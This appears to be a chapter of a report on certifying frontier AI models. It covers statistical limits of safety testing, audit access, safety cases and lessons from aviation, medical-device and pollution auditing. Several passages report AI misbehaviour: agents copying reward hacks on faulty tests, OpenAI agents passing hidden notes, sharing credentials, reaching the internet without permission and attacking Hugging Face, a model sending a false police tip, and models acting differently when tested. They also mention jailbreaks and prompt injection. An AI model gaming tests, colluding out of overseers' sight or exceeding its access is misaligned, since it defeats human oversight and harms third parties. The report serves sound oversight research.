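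This finding has two limitations. All the models came from Anthropic, and the study treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is debatable when the instructions contradict each other. A team that missed more patients also saved more money, as half of its instructions required. Even so, a hospital that relied on single-agent tests when buying the software would find that it behaved differently than expected.

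In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether cheating spreads between agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks for passing it and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

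| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat by a teammate, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat by a teammate, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but other agents still copied them. The wording of the instructions also mattered. Among agents working alone who were told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and instructions without that sentence.

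Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over three rounds on the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat. The cheating didn't always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Still, a model that cheats 7% of the time in a solo test can cheat 94% of the time after one bad example, with the same weights and the same rule against cheating. The figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and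 every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

A certificate for a group would have to specify the number of agents, their roles, what they can read of each other's work and which of them is responsible for safety. Even if the certificate covered only one copy of Petrel, Skerry would have to verify that separate copies have no shared storage where they could leave one another messages. OpenAI had not set up its agents as a team, but from May 2026 they left one another notes in the internal package service, and by July they were using such notes to share login details.

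### The developer

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to a cyber test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected service offline and fixed some flaws, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet the next day. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages were, and accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

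Tern might have an excellent policy for such cases and still make the same mistake. An auditor would want to know who receives an alert overnight, whether that person can stop a test without asking a manager whose deadline depends on it, and when somebody last stopped one. The same questions apply to halting a release. A drill would be better evidence than the policy, since Skerry could raise a false alarm and see whether anybody stopped the test.

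Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some training and releases, and that some teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their previous work. An auditor can check whether Tern wrote such criteria before the pause and met them before restarting.

Developers can report only the incidents they know about. Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it, and told the police nine or ten days later (accounts of the date differ). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* says sources told Reuters that OpenAI didn't know what had happened until the attack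 was over. If a scheme's reporting deadline started only on discovery, a developer could avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents.

Skerry should therefore audit how Tern searches its records as well as what it reports. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering files for METR. An auditor could plant a few invented incidents in Tern's logs and count how many the company finds. The number of incidents a developer reports is a poor measure of its safety. OpenAI disclosed six cases of concerning behaviour in September, and a competitor that disclosed none may have searched less.

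The audit also has to cover models that customers never use. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, and some of the earliest warning signs came from training runs, long before any release decision. A certificate that Tern needs only for release would come too late to prevent a similar attack.

Tern could reasonably object that no outside body can approve every experiment in a research laboratory. Skerry could instead audit the controls that apply to all experiments. Anthropic, for example, now uses a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably. Skerry could check that Tern has similar controls on every internal model above a capability threshold, and test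 them with a harmless escape attempt.

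## How strong a conclusion the tests can support

Suppose Tern repairs Petrel's filters, Skerry sends 3,000 new hazardous requests, and the filters block every one. Skerry can then calculate an upper limit on how often the filters are likely to fail, but it can't conclude that they will never fail.

### The rule of three

Assume that each request gets past the filters with the same probability, *p*, and that the results are independent. The filters then block one request with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* requests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run becomes less likely as *p* rises, and it would happen only 5% of the time when

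(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 clean trials the bound is 1 in 1,000, though the true rate may be far lower. If the filters failed more often than 1 in 1,000, Skerry would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

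Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If Skerry's grader overlooks half of the harmful answers, 3,000 clean results support about the same conclusion as 1,500 from a grader that misses none.

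A bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate still allows many failures if a model receives enough messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The expected number of failures is roughly the number of queries times the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also uses this as a first approximation. If Petrel received a billion messages a day and they all resembled Skerry's requests, the bound would allow a million failures a day.

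Most messages are harmless. If one in 100,000 is hazardous, then each day Petrel receives 10,000 hazardous requests and the bound allows up to ten failures. Skerry would need 30,000 trials without a failure to lower that limit to one.

Tests of ordinary size usually catch common faults but often miss rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a set of 520 prompts, the size of the popular benchmark AdvBench. A model that fails on 1 in 100 prompts would pass every prompt in the set only 0.5% of the time. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 would do so 59% of the time, and one that fails on 1 in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time.

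The number of trials needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks a model is equally likely to have a given failure rate or half that rate. To approve the model, this regulator would need 915 trials without a failure if the higher rate is 1 in 100, but about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

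### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate this by testing. That would take about 342,000 years with one aircraft flying day and night, or 342 years with a fleet of 1,000.

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing alone cannot establish such rates for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. Littlewood and Strigini used a different statistical method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based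 Systems* and got a similar answer. They found that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t*, so a billion hours without failure would give only an even chance of a billion more.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't overcome the limits of testing. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each repair tends to improve reliability less than the last. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Tern would probably see the same diminishing returns as it repaired Petrel's filters, and any repair might introduce a new fault.

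An AI developer has an advantage over an aircraft manufacturer because it can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Three billion short prompts would be expensive but possible. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the method of judging the results can be trusted. If Skerry's automatic grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, three billion prompts would produce 300,000 false alarms, while a more lenient grader might miss the few real failures.

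### How aviation copes

Airlines nevertheless fly aircraft whose software nobody has tested for a billion hours. Regulators accept these aircraft based on redundancy analysis, disciplined development and service history.

Redundancy analysis replaces one impossible test with several feasible ones. If two computers each break down once in 100,000 hours, and their breakdowns are independent, both will break down in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Independence is a reasonable assumption for parts that wear out, if engineers give them separate casings and power supplies. Butler and Finelli argue that it isn't reasonable for software, because separate teams of programmers can make the same mistakes. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures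 had been independent.

The same problem would affect AI safeguards. If Petrel had two filters that each missed one hazardous request in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one request in a million. But if Tern trained both filters on the same examples, a strange phrasing that gets past one may well get past the other. Skerry could check by testing the pair together, but it would need three million trials without a joint miss to support a claim of one in a million.

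Certification has relied mostly on disciplined development to address design faults in software. The avionics guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit for software errors, because the available methods didn't "yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. They prescribed good practice and documentation instead. That is sensible, but a good record supports only limited confidence. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe versions of Petrel, the probability that the eleventh is safe would be 11/12, or about 92%, provided that it is similar to the first ten.

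Service history works best when manufacturers change designs in small steps and leave each version in use long enough to build up a record. A popular model could build up a record of a billion messages in a day. But Tern updates Petrel every two and a half weeks, and Petrel's failures are harder to notice than a plane crash, since a customer who gets help with a weapon, for example, has no reason to report it.

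Britain's nuclear industry was more cautious. Under guidelines from the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so they needed separate safety mechanisms as well. An AI scheme could similarly cap the reliability a developer can claim for any one filter. However well its filter did in tests, Tern would then have to add other protections, such as account checks or limits on the tools Petrel can use.

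### Why the formula is too optimistic for AI

The rule of three assumes that Skerry's requests are independent samples of the requests Petrel will receive in use. In practice, testers often write a modest number of basic requests and reword each one many times. If the filters block one wording, they will probably block most of the others, so the extra wordings add little evidence.

Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of wordings of each request and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 25 wordings and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Skerry's 3,000 requests therefore count as only about 880 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300. A skilled attacker's hundred attempts, each based on the last, should count as a single trial.

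Users' requests also differ from testers' requests. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the sets resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison was with ordinary users rather than attackers. But unless Skerry has reason to think that its requests resemble those Petrel will receive, a clean result puts no limit on failures in use, which might all occur in a language that Skerry never tried.

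Attackers make this worse because they look for the weakest point. If one phrasing in 100,000 defeats the filters, 3,000 random phrasings have a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such weak points. They estimate the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the method assumes that later queries are of the same kind as the test queries, and their misuse tests covered only attackers who don't adapt.

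Skerry may therefore learn more by hiring skilled attackers than by writing more prompts. If a team can break into 90% of badly protected models and 10% of well-protected ones, its failure against Petrel would multiply the odds that Petrel is well protected by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence on whether a model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. But if the team can also break into 85% of well-protected models, its failure against Petrel would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Skerry should first try the team on models whose weaknesses it already knows, because a high success rate alone doesn't show that the team can tell good protection from bad.

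None of these corrections deals with evaluation awareness. If Petrel behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, running more trials only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

### What access adds

An assessor can also strengthen the evidence by examining more than a model's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) is an early full statement of this argument. It distinguishes "black-box" access, which allows only queries, from "white-box" access to a model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to information about its training and deployment. Interviews with staff are another source of evidence.

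| Access | What Skerry could do | What it might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers | Whether the filters fail on the requests Skerry thought of |
| Weights and internal calculations | Compute stronger attacks, train Petrel further, study how it reaches an answer | Whether Petrel has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use |
| Training and deployment records | Read the code, data, documentation and results of internal tests | Whether Tern trained Petrel on the test questions or already knew of a fault |
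| Staff and management records | Interview engineers and read the minutes of release decisions | Whether anyone raised a warning that never reached the test report |

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives some idea of how much work access can save. It estimates how often small open models still failed after further training meant to make failures rarer. In the main example, a model failed if it wrote a password-style check whose running time could leak a secret. Two thousand ordinary runs typically produced no failures.

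The method requires the model from before and after this training, including the probability each version gives to every possible next word or part of a word. The researchers use the difference between the two versions to push the model in the opposite direction from the training, past its starting point, until it fails often. In the example, this amplified model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12%. They use the probabilities of the failing answers to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes along this path, then extend the trend back to the trained model. If the rate fell sixfold per step over 5.5 steps, for instance, 12% would become about 6 in a million.

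With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates near 1 in 100,000. Direct testing can require hundreds of thousands of runs to measure rates that low. Thirty-seven of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method could help Skerry if Tern supplied both versions of Petrel, but only for a failure that Skerry had already defined, since it doesn't search for unknown dangers. The trend might also change at rates too low for anyone to check directly.

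Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, partly by how much access the auditor has. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They describe it as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. An AAL-2 audit uses more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and covers the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet.

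These levels measure how much a reader must take on trust, not how safe a model is. An AAL-4 audit could find that Petrel is dangerous. A certificate should therefore state its assurance level as well as its result, because "no failures found" is weaker evidence if Tern chose which records the auditor could read. Developers have good reasons to limit access, since each additional person who can see the weights or the attack results could leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

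### Building and attacking a safety case

A safety case combines such evidence into an argument. Suppose Tern wants to release Petrel in its document-sorting service, although the model crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. A small safety case might look like this:

- **Main claim:** Petrel will not enable a person with ordinary IT skills to break into a hospital through this service.
  - **Claim 1:** Petrel cannot carry out the attack itself.
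    - Evidence: an inspection found that the service gives it no internet access or hacking tools.
  - **Claim 2:** A customer cannot get enough advice to carry out the attack.
    - Evidence: in the original test the filters blocked 97% of 4,000 hazardous requests, and Tern closes an account after one blocked request.
  - **Claim 3:** Nobody can run Petrel without the filters.
    - Evidence: access logs, and a failed attempt by hired hackers to copy the weights.

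Tern supports claim 2 with a calculation. An attacker with ordinary skills would need at least ten hazardous answers, and each request has a 3% chance of getting through. The chance of ten successes in a row is 0.03 to the tenth power, or about 6 in 10 quadrillion.

This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that each request succeeds or fails independently. But a universal jailbreak that works once will probably work ten times. An attacker could also open a new account after each block and keep the answers already obtained. Skerry could test both objections by giving skilled attackers a few weeks and as many ordinary accounts as they can open. If they get ten useful answers, claim 2 is false, no matter how many individual requests the filters blocked.

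Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious approach, which is to estimate the probability that such an assumption is wrong and suppose that the system fails whenever it is. If Skerry thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will find a universal jailbreak before Tern can repair the filters, it should allow for at least a 10% chance that claim 2 fails, however small Tern's number is.

The assessor must also look for missing branches. The certificate's conditions ban outside tools, but a customer could copy Petrel's answers into another AI system that has them. Or Petrel might follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. Tern could add a claim about each, but nobody can prove that the list is complete. Combining several kinds of evidence does help. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, a good development record and a long failure-free test together justified more confidence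 than either alone, though not dramatically more.

### Whether the science is ready

The AI Security Institute initially thought the science was too young for anyone to certify that a system is safe, but it still considered evaluations valuable for checking companies' claims and finding safeguards to improve. It recently supported OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. That rating is a finding of danger, so supporting it is compatible with the institute's early doubts about certifying safety.

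Other specialists think that how strong a conclusion tests can support depends on the claim. Kaur argues that existing tests can already support useful conclusions about common harms. But with a budget of 100,000 independent trials, a clean result is only weak evidence about harms rarer than roughly 1 in 70,000. For these rarer harms, Kaur advises stating that clean tests cannot certify that category of harm at a feasible scale, and naming the other evidence the developer relies on. Brundage and colleagues recommend starting with AAL-1 audits while researchers work on the higher levels.

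Butler and Finelli considered two options for life-critical software, accepting a less demanding reliability requirement or giving up on demonstrating reliability by experiment, and liked neither. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were more open to relaxing the requirement. They suggested that regulators could set a less strict one for some systems early in their operation, and treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk, without overstating the technical evidence.

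Skerry could issue a provisional certificate stating that Petrel's repaired filters blocked all of 3,000 independently written single-message requests, that this result supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for similar requests, and that Skerry has not established a limit on the failure rate against determined attackers. The certificate would last six months at most. Following Brundage and colleagues' proposal for audit findings, it would also lapse as soon as one of its main assumptions stopped being true, for example because Tern changed the filters.

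Some customers will probably remember the word "certified" and forget the conditions, but refusing to issue certificates wouldn't stop Tern from releasing Petrel, and those customers would then have only Tern's own claims. A narrow certificate seems worthwhile when a few failures a day would be tolerable, as they might be if the filters let through only clumsy advice on phishing emails. If a single failure could help somebody start an epidemic, 3,000 trials without a failure are far too few, and Skerry should refuse to certify the filters as adequate protection on that evidence.

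## Who issues certificates and who pays

If Skerry refuses to certify Petrel's filters, Tern may take its business to another certifying body. How easily Skerry can refuse depends on who chose it, who pays it and who checks its work. Other industries use four main kinds of issuer.

| Issuer | Who usually pays | Main strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Taxpayers, and applicants through fees | Legal powers; applicants can't shop around | Too few experts; leaders who side with industry |
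| Agency that delegates to the maker's employees | The maker, through salaries | Detailed knowledge of the product | Bad news never reaches the agency |
| Accredited private body chosen by the maker | The maker, through fees | Capacity that grows with demand | Competition to be lenient or to look less closely |
| Industry-funded body under state supervision | Every firm in the industry, through compulsory fees | Money for experts; no rival body to switch to | Influence of large or respected members |

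### Government agencies

An agency such as the FDA can demand documents, penalize companies that lie and refuse an application without losing a customer. Manufacturers pay the FDA a fee to review a new heart valve, but if it refuses the application, they can't take it to another US regulator. The fee is therefore less of a problem than one paid to a private body. However, it comes with targets for how quickly the FDA should decide, which gives the industry some influence.

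Agencies have trouble hiring people who could earn more in industry, and hiring would be especially hard for frontier AI. Agency leaders can also be too close to the companies they regulate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how FAA managers overruled their technical experts over lightning protection on the Boeing 787. In a draft survey of employees in the FAA's safety organisation, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would go unaddressed.

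### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets approved employees of manufacturers do much of its certification work. At Boeing, these "authorised representatives" stay on the payroll while they judge for the FAA whether the company's designs meet the rules. They know the aircraft better than any outsider and can catch a fault while it is still cheap to fix.

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found a series of occasions when Boeing could have dealt with the danger:

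- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed.
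- In 2015, an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design.
- In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speeds, without analysing what would happen if the new version failed. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the change, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.
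- In June 2016, an authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight. Colleagues dismissed them, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that FAA test pilots knew about the redesign, but that briefings to other FAA staff played it down. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

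The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure killed all 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures didn't prevent this, because the ban only works if someone recognises that a failure could be catastrophic, and Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical. The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This is more worrying than if they had broken a rule, because better enforcement of the same process might not have prevented the crashes.

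Delegates can also find it hard to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Senate Commerce Committee also describes a General Electric employee who had to both prepare engines to pass tests and test those same engines on the FAA's behalf.

Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX Report May Boost Effort to Reform U.S. Airplane Certification* (2020) reported that two senators had introduced a reform bill that June. In December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and the FAA to approve individual delegates. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that the act also allows larger penalties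 for putting undue pressure on delegates. According to The Air Current, an expert panel later found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

The FAA has since returned some of the work to Boeing. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that Boeing and FAA inspectors had taken weekly turns issuing airworthiness certificates since September 2025, and that their findings were similar. In July 2026 the FAA therefore let Boeing certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The comparison was a sensible test, though Boeing's staff presumably knew the FAA was watching. The test also covered only individual aircraft, whereas the MCAS fault was in the design.

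Like the FAA, an AI regulator might want to delegate work to the company's own engineers, because nobody knows Petrel as well as Tern's engineers do. It would then need to protect their pay and speak to them without their managers present. Another current proposal, listed by the Center for Democracy and Technology, is to place outside assessors inside AI companies. The assessors would learn the product firsthand, and someone other than the company would pay their salaries. After a few years in the same office, however, they might start to think like Tern's staff.

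### Private bodies and the PIP breast implants

In the European Union, manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices choose and pay the notified body that assesses them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that time it never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

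PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if evidence suggests that a device may not meet the requirements, the body must take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for liability mainly to national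 law. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a separate case.

Under the ruling, a notified body that carries out few checks is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further. EU regulators have partly addressed this problem. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years, and the 2017 medical device regulation made them compulsory at least once every five years, with tests on product samples.

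PIP deliberately deceived TÜV Rheinland, so the case doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it. But a certifying body that competes for clients has little reason to do expensive checks that the rules don't require. CDEI warns of a "race to the bottom" in which poor certificates also damage trust in good ones.

For Tern, the equivalent of a delivery note might be the bill for computing time. Tern could leave a training run out of the change log, but the run would still use electricity and thousands of chips. Skerry should therefore have the right to compare the log with the bill, even when it has no reason to suspect Tern.

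### UL and factory inspections

American product safety also relies on private certifying bodies that manufacturers choose and pay, but the checks are stricter. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, lets employers use certain equipment, including much electrical equipment, only if a laboratory it recognises has certified it. The best-known laboratory, UL, began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who had to pay when a badly made product burned down a building.

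OSHA's rules require a recognised laboratory to be completely independent of the companies whose equipment it tests. After certifying a product, the laboratory must also inspect production at the factory and check that manufacturers use its mark properly. UL's inspectors usually arrive unannounced and compare the items on the production line with UL's description of the version it tested. A manufacturer that changes a component after passing the test could therefore be caught within months.

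Factory inspections may explain only part of UL's reputation. An overheating cable is easier to notice than the wrong silicone inside a patient, and if the cable catches fire, its mark shows that UL certified it. Weak filters on an AI model are more like the silicone, since most customers will never discover them. Skerry could check for them by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names and testing Petrel every few weeks.

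### Industry-funded bodies

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers. Most brokerages that deal with the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and approves its rules. FINRA can pay for specialists without asking Congress for money, and a brokerage can't switch to a more lenient competitor. Some proposals for regulating frontier AI in the United States copy this model.

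Its weakness is that members know their regulator well. Bernard Madoff had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and the two bodies examined his brokerage for years. Neither they nor the SEC uncovered the enormous fraud in its investment advice business before he confessed in December 2008. FINRA argued that it had no authority over that business. Members' influence could be a bigger problem in AI, because a few frontier developers would supply most of the regulator's budget and much of its expertise.

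### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether it matters who chooses and pays an assessor. They did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year.

Under the existing system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed new approval every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements.

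The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on an alternative. They took all 473 eligible factories in the regions around two cities and randomly placed about half of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factories had to accept them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
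- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had put most of their readings just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention.

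| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported higher pollution in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

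Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties. More accurate reports apparently changed behaviour only where factories expected a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

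The new system cost about $1,300 per factory, compared with tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment of auditors by software across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

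### Choosing and paying AI assessors

An AI scheme could copy all of these measures. A regulator would assign Skerry to Tern and pay Skerry from a fund that all frontier developers contribute to, and a second laboratory would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If Skerry skewed its results for five clients, there would be a 67% chance of a back-check on at least one of them. Back-checks would be easier to interpret than in Gujarat because the second laboratory could test exactly the same weights with the same settings, whereas a factory's waste water changes from day to day.

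Accuracy bonuses would need more care, because a laboratory with better tools might find an ability that Skerry had honestly missed. The laboratory should first repeat Skerry's test exactly, to check whether Skerry reported it truthfully, and only then try a stronger test. Paying Skerry for each fault it found would be a mistake, because it could fill its reports with trivial faults.

Random assignment is harder when few organisations can do the work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but probably only a handful of organisations can attack a simulated network as well as the AI Security Institute. Each would also need time to learn Tern's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for such complex work, so Skerry might serve Tern for three years and then hand over to another body. Recognising more assessors would help, but CDEI points out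 that lenient accreditation threatens quality, while strict accreditation keeps out new firms with better methods.

Assessors of frontier AI also depend on developers for access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the researchers' private report contained more than 100. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

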